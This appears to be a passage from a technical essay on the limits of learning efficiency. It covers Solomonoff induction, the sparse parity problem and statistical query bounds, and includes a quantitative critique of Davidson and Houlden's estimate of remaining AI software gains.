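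The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol. A simple program can produce the whole sequence by running a copy of the predictor and applying the same rule. Solomonoff's predictor would learn this sequence after losing about as many bits as the program is long.

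The argument proves that every real learner falls infinitely far short of the ideal on some source. But it is weak evidence about ordinary text, because the source of the text would have to contain a copy of the learner and work against it.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot use both of their usual replies to criticism. They answer worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that all versions make the same predictions in the long run, and they answer worries about computability by suggesting a computable approximation. But no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run, so the first reply does not apply to it.

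The obvious approximation is also far too slow. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a way to search all programs for one that solves a problem whose answers are easy to check. The search runs every program in parallel and gives a program of *l* bits a share of 2^(−*l*) of the available time. If a program of *l* bits finds and checks an answer in *t* steps, the search finds it in about 2^*l* × *t* steps. Levin search is the fastest possible method in the technical sense that it is slower than any fixed program by only a constant factor.

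That factor doubles with every bit of program length. Even if testing a program took one FLOP, 10^24 FLOP (the usual estimate for a human lifetime) would be enough to find only programs of about 80 bits, or ten typed characters. The 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor would be enough for 136 bits, or 17 characters. People and neural networks learn things that take millions of characters to write down, so they must find good explanations without testing every candidate one by one. Such shortcuts cannot work for every source if cryptographers are right that some short programs produce output no efficient learner can predict.

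Solomonoff's guarantee therefore limits sample efficiency but not compute efficiency, because it measures a learner's loss in bits and leaves out the computation needed to make the predictions. A method that came close to this limit on sample efficiency might need more computation than today's methods, or less.

### Training networks on random programs

A network can approximate a Bayesian mixture without listing any hypotheses. Suppose we repeatedly draw a coin from a box, toss it 100 times and train a network to predict each toss from the ones before. The network's average loss is lowest when its predictions match those of the Bayesian mixture over the coins in the box. If training succeeds, the network will adjust its predictions to a new coin within a few tosses, even though its parameters no longer change. Its prior is the mix of sources that produced the training data, which here is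 the mix of coins in the box.

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this to approximate Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each one for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, which was up to 256 symbols long. Each network trained on up to 64 million sequences, over 500,000 training steps of 128 sequences each. Most random programs print something dull, so the researchers drew programs from a distribution that made interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that the prior still covers every computable source after this kind of change.

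They first tested the method on a simpler family of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The Bayesian mixture for this family has an exact formula, and large transformers trained on data from these sources matched it almost perfectly. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce an ideal learner for simple sources.

The evidence for random programs is weaker, because nobody can calculate the ideal predictions. The networks did better than a limit calculated from the programs' lengths, but the researchers describe this limit as rather loose. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 tasks, including arithmetic and reversing a string. Larger networks did better throughout. But when the sequences were four times as long as in training, transformers did badly even on the simpler family, where the exact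 formula still works.

Genewein and colleagues think something similar happens in large language models. Human writing comes from many different sources, so a model trained on it has to infer the kind of source from the beginning of a document. One piece of evidence is that such models can handle data unlike anything they were trained on. A 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, trained on text, compressed small images to 48% of their original size and speech recordings to 21%. PNG, an image format, compressed the images to 62%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the recordings to 30%. These percentages exclude the size of the model.

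Some evidence also counts against the comparison. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions should not drift in a foreseeable direction, because a Bayesian who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violated this rule. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this result and say that the gap between practical models and the ideal remains large. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that Solomonoff's guarantee does not automatically extend to transformers. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison and argues that substantial self-improvement would require building explicit symbolic models.

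If language models are approximately Bayesian, the number of examples they need depends on the stage of learning. A trained model may need very few examples in its prompt to recognize a familiar kind of task, but it first needed trillions of tokens of training to acquire its prior, roughly as people acquired theirs through evolution.

### How small errors become large ones

A network that comes close to the ideal on average can still be far from it on particular sources. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how large this gap can be. Suppose a network's expected total loss on a sequence is only 0.01 bits higher than the ideal mixture's, and a particular source accounts for one in a million training sequences. The ideal mixture would lose at most 20 extra bits on that source. The network could lose on the order of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 bits, because a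 loss that rare would add only about 0.01 bits to its average.

This can happen when a sequence begins in a way that almost never occurs in training. The network could then make useless predictions for thousands of symbols while barely raising its average loss. For Solomonoff's prior, the possible damage grows exponentially with the complexity of the source, and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, some close approximation does this badly.

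More training on the neglected sources helps a great deal. If developers increased the share of such a family from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the network still came within 0.01 bits of the new ideal, the average extra loss on that family would fall to several bits. A model can therefore have a lot of room to improve on rare subjects even when its overall loss is close to the best possible, and better data may be the cheapest way to improve it.

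### Better priors from artificial data

Researchers have also tried to use random programs to improve ordinary models. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, asks whether random data can prepare a model for any task before the task is known. Purely random symbols would teach the model nothing, so he passes random data through random computations to give it structure. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) searches for programs whose output best prepares a transformer for a given task. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model only on artificial sequences, so the model has to work out everything it knows about a real language from its prompt.

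A good universal prior should in theory save a learner a lot of data, but the savings measured so far, as in Stern and colleagues' experiments, have been small. One explanation, from Solomonoff's theory, is that a prior covering every computable source gives each one, including human language, very little weight. Real text has the advantage of being written by people about things people care about.

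Other researchers have built the preference for short descriptions into training. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network with no earlier training to approximate the best possible compression of a set of visual puzzles. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, a simple solution that worked well on new cases scored best under this objective, but standard training methods failed to find it from random starting parameters.

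## When the data suffice but the computation does not: sparse parity

A learner can have enough data to determine the answer and still have no practical way to compute it. The standard example is sparse parity, a puzzle whose solution takes only a few dozen bits to write down. Theorists have proved that a learner that sees only approximate averages over the data needs an enormous number of those averages to solve it, and ordinary neural network training is close to this kind of learning. Sparse parity is therefore one of the few cases with a theoretical upper limit on compute efficiency, although it is unclear how much of what AI systems have to learn resembles it.

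### Finding ten switches among a hundred

Imagine a panel of 100 switches, ten of which secretly control a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of those ten are up. Each example shows a random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is on, and the learner has to work out which ten matter. In general, the label is the parity (odd or even) of *k* hidden bits among *n*. The problem is "sparse" when *k* is much smaller than *n*.

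There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten switches from 100. A wrong choice predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 44 examples, about one wrong choice is left on average, and ten more examples reduce the chance that any remains to about one in a thousand. With unlimited computation, Solomonoff's predictor would need little more data than this.

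A learner that tests the choices one by one may have to go through the whole list. For 100 switches this is feasible, since most wrong choices fail within two or three examples and a modern graphics chip could finish in seconds. But with 1,000 switches, 20 of them hidden, there are 3.4 × 10^41 choices, more than the FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor. The number of examples needed rises only from 44 to 138, while the work grows by 28 orders of magnitude.

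### Why averages reveal almost nothing

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model of learning, in which the learner never sees an individual example. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, explains that the learner names a property of labelled examples, such as "the first two switches match and the lamp is on", and receives the probability of that property to within a tolerance τ. Each query is equivalent to averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples. Many learning algorithms need only such averages, so random errors in the labels have little effect on them.

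Averages are nearly useless for parity because different parities are uncorrelated. To see why, write +1 for a switch that is down and −1 for one that is up. The parity of a set *S* is then the product of its switches, χ_S(*x*) = Π *x_i*, which is −1 when an odd number are up. Now compare two different sets:

1. Multiply their parities together. The result is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree.
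2. A switch in both sets appears twice in this product, and its square is always 1, so it drops out.
3. The product that remains contains only switches in exactly one of the two sets. Since the sets differ, there is at least one.
4. Flipping that switch changes the sign of the product. It is equally likely to be up or down, so the product averages zero.

The two parities therefore agree exactly half the time. A learner that has nine of the ten switches right predicts the lamp no better than one that has none right, so it can't tell that it is getting closer to the answer.

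Queries about functions other than parities don't help much. Because the 1.7 × 10^13 parities are uncorrelated, the squares of any one function's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation above 0.01 with that function. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query that comes back as zero rules out only those parities, so the learner needs roughly a billion queries for a reasonable chance of success. It could ask for more precise answers, but an answer ten times as precise takes 100 times as many examples.

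Blum and others had proved a more general theorem in 1994. If a family contains *d* nearly uncorrelated rules, a learner needs at least ½*d*^(1/3) queries, or a tolerance finer than the inverse of that number, to do noticeably better than guessing. For the lamp this is only about 13,000 queries, far less than the direct count, but the theorem applies to any such family, however much the learner computes between queries.

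### What gradients can see

Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter shifted slightly, and it averages these numbers over a batch of examples. Each step is therefore much like a set of statistical queries. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much such an average can depend on the hidden rule. If the rule is equally likely to be any of |H| uncorrelated rules, the variance of the gradient across those rules is at most

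G² / |H|

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For the lamp, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically no larger than G divided by 4 million. The random error in a batch of *m* examples is around G/√*m*, so the signal would stand out clearly only in batches of more than about 10^13 examples. The bound applies to every network design, however large or deep.

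Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on parities in which each of the *d* bits had a 50% chance of belonging to the hidden set. Learning became harder as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

Networks do better when the hidden set is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tried 15 network configurations on puzzles with *n* = 10 to 30 bits, of which *k* = 2 to 4 were hidden. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every puzzle within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, which is close to the best that any statistical query algorithm can do. The exponent increased on larger puzzles.

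In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped to zero. The evidence is against random guessing as the explanation, although the pattern looks like guessing that eventually succeeds. In a million runs no network succeeded unusually early, whereas with random guessing some would have. The time to success depended mostly on the network's starting parameters and much less on which examples it was trained on. Beyond a certain point larger networks were no faster, although they should have been if each part were guessing independently.

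The networks were making slow progress that the loss did not show. An artificial neuron that starts with equal weights on all the switches responds when most of them are +1. The gradient for each weight depends on the parity of the hidden set multiplied by that weight's switch. If the switch is in the hidden set, it cancels out and leaves a parity of *k* − 1 switches. Otherwise the product is a parity of *k* + 1 switches. The neuron's majority vote correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, so the gradient is slightly larger for switches in the hidden set. The difference is around *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) examples, or about 27,000 for four hidden switches among 30. Training gradually amplifies this difference until the network can use it. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that nearly all of the training time passes while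 the error is still at least 49%.

A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. The puzzle still takes a lot of computation, though, because the progress the curve hides is slow, and it gets slower with each additional hidden switch.

### A fast solution that noise defeats

The lower bound covers learners that use averages, but a learner that looks at individual examples can solve the clean puzzle easily. Let *h_i* be 1 if switch *i* matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation, in which the *h_i* of the switches that are up add to an odd number if the lamp is on and an even number if it is off. With three switches, suppose the lamp is on when switches 1 and 2 are up, on when 2 and 3 are up, and off when all three are up. The first example means that *h_1* + *h_2* is odd and the third that *h_1* + *h_2* + *h_3* is even, so *h_3* must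 be 1. The second example then gives *h_2* = 0, and the first gives *h_1* = 1.

This method, Gaussian elimination, solves the puzzle with 100 switches from about 100 examples in roughly a million steps. It doesn't use the fact that only ten switches matter, so it works equally well if 50 do.

Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds many examples together and the errors accumulate. Blum and colleagues show that if a share η of the labels are wrong, the sum of *s* labels is right with probability

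½ + ½(1 − 2η)^*s*

Elimination typically has to add about 50 examples together to work out one of the 100 unknowns. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the probability that the sum is correct exceeds 50% by less than one part in 10^15. Elimination therefore no longer works, even though roughly 230 noisy examples would be almost enough to identify the ten switches.

| Labels | Method | Examples | Work for 10 hidden switches among 100 |
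|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Testing every choice | about 44 | up to 1.7 × 10^13 choices |
| All correct | Gaussian elimination | about 100 | about 10^6 steps |
| A quarter wrong | Testing every choice | about 230 | up to 1.7 × 10^13 choices |
| Correct or noisy | Averages accurate to 0.01 | at least 10,000 | roughly 10^9 averages |

Blum and colleagues found a somewhat faster method for noisy parities with any number of hidden bits. It collects far more examples than it strictly needs and looks for pairs that match on a block of switches. Adding such a pair cancels the whole block, so the method reaches an answer by adding together far fewer examples. This cuts the time from about 2^*n* to 2^(O(*n*/log *n*)), which is still enormous for large *n*. The method also gave the first proof that some rules are learnable from noisy data in a reasonable time but not with statistical queries.

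Most researchers believe that any method for noisy sparse parity needs time that grows as *n* to a power proportional to *k*, and several encryption schemes depend on this being true. Nobody has proved it, so the ceiling is proven only for learners that use averages and is still a conjecture for learners in general.

### When gradient descent is more than averaging

Gradient descent can sometimes do things that statistical queries cannot. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gives a proof that a network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parity. The network needs very carefully chosen starting parameters, which in effect make it a general-purpose computer that runs another algorithm through the training steps. With large batches and a little noise in the gradients, no choice of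 starting parameters makes this possible.

Precision explains the difference between small and large batches. One example changes the average over a batch of *b* examples by about 1/*b*, so the average carries information about single examples only if the computer rounds more finely than that. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proved that gradient descent can imitate any learning algorithm if rounding errors are below 1/(8*b*), which is one part in 8,000 for a batch of 1,000. When the batch is much larger than the inverse square of the rounding error, gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries.

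These proofs show that the lower bound does not apply to all gradient descent. But they depend on artificial starting parameters that build a parity solver into the network, which nobody would do to train a language model. Barak and colleagues' experiments included runs with single-example batches and ordinary random starting parameters, and those networks still seemed to need about as many steps as the query model predicts.

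### Learning one step at a time

Sparse parity is hard because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the labels, so a small change to the labels can make it easy. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 bits. One was the parity of ten bits. The other was the sum of ten parities, those of the first bit, the first two bits, the first three, and so on up to all ten.

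The network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity alone, although the sum includes that parity as its last term. The first term makes the label correlate with the first bit, so a learner can find that bit by checking each of the 30 bits. It can then find the second by checking each of the other 29 together with the first. Finding all ten bits this way takes at most 255 checks, compared with 30 million possible sets of ten. Measurements during training confirmed that the network learned the terms in order.

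The same paper proves that a certain type of network can learn any function with this structure in reasonable time if it is trained one layer at a time. It suggests that natural concepts are often built this way, as when a network recognizes a car partly from its doors and wheels. The researchers conjecture that ordinary gradient descent fails again if the lower steps are missing, so that the sum starts with a product of many bits.

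Labeling each intermediate step has a similar effect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks *k* small pictures, each with a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. They trained some networks only on the final answer and others also on the slope of each line. The second group learned much faster. Once *k* was large enough, the first group made no visible progress even with 20,000 training steps, eight times as many as the second group had.

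In the lamp puzzle, a teacher could show the learner the parity of the first hidden switch, then of the first two, and so on. The learner could then find the ten switches one at a time with at most 955 checks (100 + 99 + … + 91). A worked solution in a textbook helps a student similarly. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the learner has received different data. For tasks that resemble parity, better data may reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude when no change to the network would.

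### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

Intermediate labels are expensive if people have to write them, but a learner can sometimes produce its own. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, study an artificial language in which they can calculate how much this helps. A sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A randomly chosen rule replaces it with a short string of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after *L* rounds the string consists of visible tokens. Each level has *v* symbols, and each hidden symbol has *m* possible replacements. With *m* = 2, for example, the symbol *a* might become either 000 or 101.

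The learner never sees *a*, but it can detect that 000 and 101 appear in the same contexts, as "doctor" and "physician" do in English. It can then treat them as one unit and look for patterns among such units. The learner identifies a unit by its correlation with something else in the sentence, and each rule that separates the two weakens this correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*. A learner that predicts visible tokens has to relate high-level units to tokens many rules below them. If it instead predicts its own units, known as latent variables, it always compares things separated by the same small number of rules.

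The table gives the number of sentences each kind of learner needs when *v* = 16 and *m* = 8, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner predicts | Formula | Depth 4 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for the whole sentence | *m*^*L* | 4,096 | 1 × 10^9 |
| Visible tokens | *v* × *m*^(*L*+1) | 520,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Its own latent variables | *v* × *m*^3 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

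Korchinski and colleagues proved the last formula for an algorithm that repeatedly groups strings with similar surroundings. The proof assumes that no valid string is too rare and that different symbols have clearly different surroundings. It covers every level except the top symbol, which requires some labelled examples to learn. They also tested data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict, from part of an input, the internal representation that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the whole input. The number of sentences it needed grew as *m* to the power 2.8, close to the predicted 3. Transformers of matching size trained to predict hidden tokens needed about as many sentences as the token formula implies.

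Korchinski and colleagues ask whether the brain learns so efficiently because it predicts its own latent variables. In the artificial language, doing so reduces the data needed by a factor of *m*^(*L*−2) compared with token prediction. With ten replacements per symbol and seven levels, that factor would be 100,000, roughly the gap in words between a child and a current model. But nobody knows what values of *m* and *L* would suit English, or whether the formula applies at all. Unlike English, the artificial language has a fixed sentence structure, no ambiguity and no rules that apply to their own output. As a first test, the researchers propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on real data. For now, their result is a good reason to try such methods, but it doesn't establish how much data they would save on real language.

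### The entropy that a limited predictor sees

Limits on computation may also keep a real predictor's loss above the entropy rate, which is the loss of a predictor with unlimited computation. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves this with pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. For example, suppose a generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed to 2,000 bits, and a text consists of those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. Only the seed is random, so the entropy of the whole text is 1,000 bits. But an efficient predictor can do little better than guess the first 2,000 bits, so its total loss is at least nearly 2,000 bits. If the seed came first, the predictor would lose 1,000 bits on the seed and could then calculate the rest.

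The example depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

Next-bit pseudoentropy measures how random a text appears to an efficient predictor. If we could replace each bit, given the ones before it, with a bit from a more random source without any efficient test detecting the change, then the text has at least as much next-bit pseudoentropy as the replacement has entropy. Mazor and colleagues explain that next-bit pseudoentropy is essentially the lowest loss any efficient predictor can reach. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines a version with an explicit time limit and margin of error, so the pseudoentropy of the same text can vary with the time limit.

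The example also shows that predicting a text and compressing it are not always the same skill. Someone who knew the generator could store just the 1,000-bit seed, but no efficient predictor could compress the text to nearly that size. Mazor and colleagues prove that the two skills match, to within two bits per text, only for compression methods that keep texts in alphabetical order. Arithmetic coding, which turns a language model into a compressor, keeps this order.

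*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much there is to learn from data separately from the loss floor. It considers every program that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit *T*. The chosen program is the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected loss on the data. This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit added. The chosen program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. The output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

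Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cellular automata. They applied each automaton's rule 48 times to a random row of cells and trained language models to predict the result. The models quickly learned to predict it perfectly for rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 their loss fell slowly throughout training, which implies high epiplexity. Each rule takes only eight bits to specify, so all three would look equally simple to a learner with unlimited computation. This may be one reason experiments with artificial training data have had such mixed results, since a slightly different rule can produce data that are trivial to predict, too hard to predict, or full of learnable structure.

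Epiplexity and pseudoentropy do not capture what makes sparse parity hard, because they account for the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find it. A program that contains the list of ten hidden switches is short and fast, so by these definitions the lamp is easy to predict. However, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity in practice by training networks and counting the computation used, so their estimates include some of the computation spent on the search.

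### Whether natural data resemble parity

Most of what we know about language suggests that it is much easier to learn than sparse parity. Counting pairs of letters, as Shannon did, already makes English more predictable, whereas a learner that knows nine of the ten hidden switches still predicts the answer no better than chance. Loss on language also falls smoothly as models grow. Korchinski and colleagues cite evidence that this follows from correlations between words that weaken gradually with distance, and a parity puzzle has no such correlations.

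But a smooth average can hide sudden gains on individual tasks. If a text contained thousands of small parity-like puzzles of different sizes, a model would solve them at different times, and its overall loss might still fall smoothly. Some text is clearly this hard. Web pages contain encrypted strings, and a document that gives the product of two large primes before the primes is far harder to predict than one that gives the primes first. More useful examples might include a bug that appears only under one combination of settings, or a disease that requires several genes together and shows no link to any one of them. Barak and colleagues left open how often language and programming tasks require such searches. The sudden jumps in ability that Du reports are consistent with such searches, but a jump can also occur when a task has many steps and the model becomes slightly more reliable at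 each one.

Children learn language with limited computation too, which is some evidence that everyday skills don't require such a search. But language might be harder for a learner without the brain's priors. If the ten hidden switches are always next to each other, for example, a learner that assumes so from the start has only 91 possibilities to check.

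## Published estimates of how much software could still improve

Forecasters combine smaller estimates to work out how much better AI software as a whole could become, because neither the theory of parity nor the entropy of text provides a total. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made an unusually detailed estimate for Forethought in August 2025. They think software could still improve by 6 to 16 OOMs after AI takes over AI research. They define that point as when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The first 2 to 6 OOMs would close the gap between such an AI and the human brain. The other 4 to 10 would be gains beyond the brain, which no known learner has achieved.

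### Seven gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Gain | Their reason | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | A human life is too short to make full use of 10^14 synapses | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | Researchers spend at most 8 hours a day learning about their field | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
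| Better data | Lessons could be clearer and include demonstrations of superhuman work | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Fewer physical constraints | Nerve signals are slow, and synapses change using only local information | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Human variation | Some people learn far better than others, and a machine could combine their advantages | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better algorithms | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best solution | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
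| Coordination | AI systems could exchange internal representations instead of words | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | | 7,290 to 9 × 10^13 | 3.9 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced the upper end to 10. They did not calculate the size of this reduction.

Only some of the ranges have a calculation behind them. The lower end for relevant data comes from dividing the 24 hours a day that a machine can study by a person's 8. The upper end allows for the time people spend on poetry, history and other subjects. The range for human variation rests on a very rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds 30 IQ points, so 100 points would be equivalent to ten times the computation. But IQ scores measure how a person ranks among other people. A score of 200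 would correspond to about one person in 80 billion, so the scale gives little idea of what such a person could do.

The range for physical constraints is a guess at the combined effect of several differences between brains and computers. Signals take time to cross the brain, and the brain can't reuse the same connection strengths in several places the way a transformer can. Gradient descent can also adjust every parameter according to its effect on the final answer, whereas a synapse changes mostly in response to nearby activity. But chips have their own constraints, such as slow memory access, and evolution could develop the brain's hardware and learning methods together.

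As evidence that algorithms could be better than the brain's, Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. They also note that the genome limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, while a program can be any length and can include knowledge written in by hand. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't help us tell whether it would be a factor of 30 or 3,000.

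Coordination is a different kind of gain because it mainly makes a team more capable. A model that shares its internal representations with others may still need just as much computation to learn French.

### The undertrained brain

The estimate for more training has by far the widest range, and its upper end comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the human brain. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assume that it receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 data points. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require 2 × 10^15, two million times as many. By this standard the brain is much too large for its data, and a smaller model trained on more data could reach the same loss with less computation.

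With the refitted constants, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain's size adds 0.007 nats to its loss and its limited data add 1.064. Together with the irreducible loss of 1.817, this makes 2.89.
2. The cheapest model with the same loss has 290 million parameters and trains on 7 billion tokens.
3. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, the brain uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the small model uses 1.2 × 10^19. The small model is therefore about 49,000 times as efficient, a gain of 4.7 OOMs.

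Other versions of the constants give similar answers:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28 | 250 million | 8.4 billion | 4.7 OOMs |
| Original fit, exponents to four decimal places | 350 million | 8.3 billion | 4.5 OOMs |
| Refit | 290 million | 7.0 billion | 4.7 OOMs |

Davidson and Houlden first read a gain of over 5 orders of magnitude off a chart. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the refit, then wrote code to calculate the gain properly and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

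The arithmetic is right, but the second step implies that a model with about 300 million parameters would match a human brain, and that one modern graphics chip running at its peak rate could train it in three and a half hours. Greene's smallest model has twice as many parameters and can't do a researcher's job. The calculation therefore fails, at least for the ability that Davidson and Houlden want to estimate.

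The implication is less absurd for predicting text, since a model with 125 million parameters beat every human player in Shlegeris and colleagues' experiment. But people who are bad at predicting the next token can still do research, so a formula for next-token loss is a poor guide to how much computation research ability requires.

The formula also assumes that a second of human experience teaches a brain no more than a token teaches a Chinchilla model. If a brain learns more from each data point, its loss is lower than 2.89, and a machine needs a larger model to match it. We can repeat the calculation on the assumption that each data point is worth many tokens, and that a machine could learn equally well from data of the same kind:

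| Tokens that one human data point is worth | Gain from more training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 OOMs |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the approximate gap in words between a child and a current model, and the gain there shrinks to a factor of two. The true value is hard to guess, because part of that gap reflects the model's wider knowledge and a data point is not a word. But a gain near 5 OOMs is possible only if the brain is no more sample-efficient than a 2022 language model.

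This assumption also conflicts with the first part of the estimate, which treats the gap between AI and the brain as improvements developers could make by building models that learn as well as a brain does. The 2022 curve would not describe those models, so developers could not use it to predict the gains from training them further.

Davidson and Houlden call the extrapolation naive and acknowledge that a brain might have a completely different balance of size and data. Their qualitative argument is still plausible, because animals don't live for thousands of years, so evolution could not give the brain all the training it might have benefited from, and many people keep getting better at their work for decades. The range of 1 to 5 OOMs allows for much of this uncertainty, but its upper half depends on a formula that fails badly when applied to people.

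### Why multiplying the ranges is misleading

Seven separate gains are very unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges, or all at the bottom. Suppose each factor is log-uniform, meaning that its logarithm is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, and that the seven are independent. The average total is the sum of the midpoints in OOMs:

3.0 + 0.74 + 1.48 + 1.24 + 0.74 + 0.98 + 0.74 = 8.9

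The variance of a log-uniform factor is the square of its width in OOMs, divided by 12. For the "more training" factor, this is 4²/12, or 1.33. The seven variances add up to 2.01, so the standard deviation of the total is 1.4 OOMs. About 90% of the probability lies between 6.6 and 11.3 OOMs, and about a quarter lies above Davidson and Houlden's upper end of 10.

This is more precise than the range of 4 to 14 only because it assumes that the seven factors are independent. But several of the gains depend on how close evolution came to the best possible learner. The closer it came, the smaller the gains from both better algorithms and removing physical constraints are likely to be. The guessed ranges may also all be too low or all be too high. If all seven factors rise and fall together, the average stays at 8.9, but every total from 3.9 to 14 becomes equally likely, which doubles the standard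 deviation.

Some gains also overlap. A better course for a trainee researcher would leave out irrelevant material and explain the rest more clearly, so the gains from relevance and quality are hard to separate. Similarly, a learning rule that adjusts distant connections could count as a better algorithm or as freedom from a physical constraint. Counting it as both would make the total too high.

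A gain that is missing from the list would make the total too low, and the standard deviation gives no warning of this.

| Assumption | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent factors | 8.9 OOMs | 1.4 |
| Seven factors that rise and fall together | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Independent, but more training gives only a factor of 2 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Independent, with an eighth factor of 10 to 1,000 | 10.9 | 1.5 |
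| Independent, but better algorithms could give 3 to 3 million | 11.4 | 2.2 |

Changing a single assumption can move the average by more than the original standard deviation. Davidson and Houlden's own simulations use a wider distribution, in which every total between 6 and 16 OOMs is equally likely and the standard deviation is 2.9 OOMs.

### More ability or less compute

Davidson and Houlden count their estimate of 16 OOMs "upwards", meaning that they hold compute fixed and ask how much more of it the old methods would need to match what better methods achieve with that amount. They think there is probably much less room "downwards", where ability stays fixed and compute shrinks, so the estimate does not mean that companies could one day train the same AI with 10^16 times less computation.

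An AI able to take over AI research is assumed to need 10^28 FLOP. Sixteen OOMs less would be 10^12 FLOP, which is too little to train such an AI, since a model that uses 10^11 parameters per token would spend that much on processing five tokens. Reading the sixteen OOMs upward leads to no such obvious contradiction, because they then describe how much compute an outdated method would waste.

Upward gains are harder to estimate for the same reason. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best use of the brain's 6 × 10^23 FLOP is to train about 74 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.97. A learner that kept the brain's ratio of synapses to data points would need 4.6 OOMs more compute to reach that loss. A learner limited to 10^9 data points could never reach it, because having so little data would keep its loss above 2.88. The upward gain is therefore either 4.6 OOMs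 or infinite, depending on whether we assume the old method gets more data as its compute grows.

The published total also combines the two directions. The gap between AI and the brain is a downward comparison of how much less compute a brain needs for the same ability, while the seven gains count upwards from the brain's level. Adding them assumes that a method as efficient as the brain at 10^24 FLOP would keep the same advantage at 10^28. No one has observed a brain with 10,000 times the usual compute, so the method might do even better at that scale, or it might hardly improve.

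### How a distant limit affects progress today

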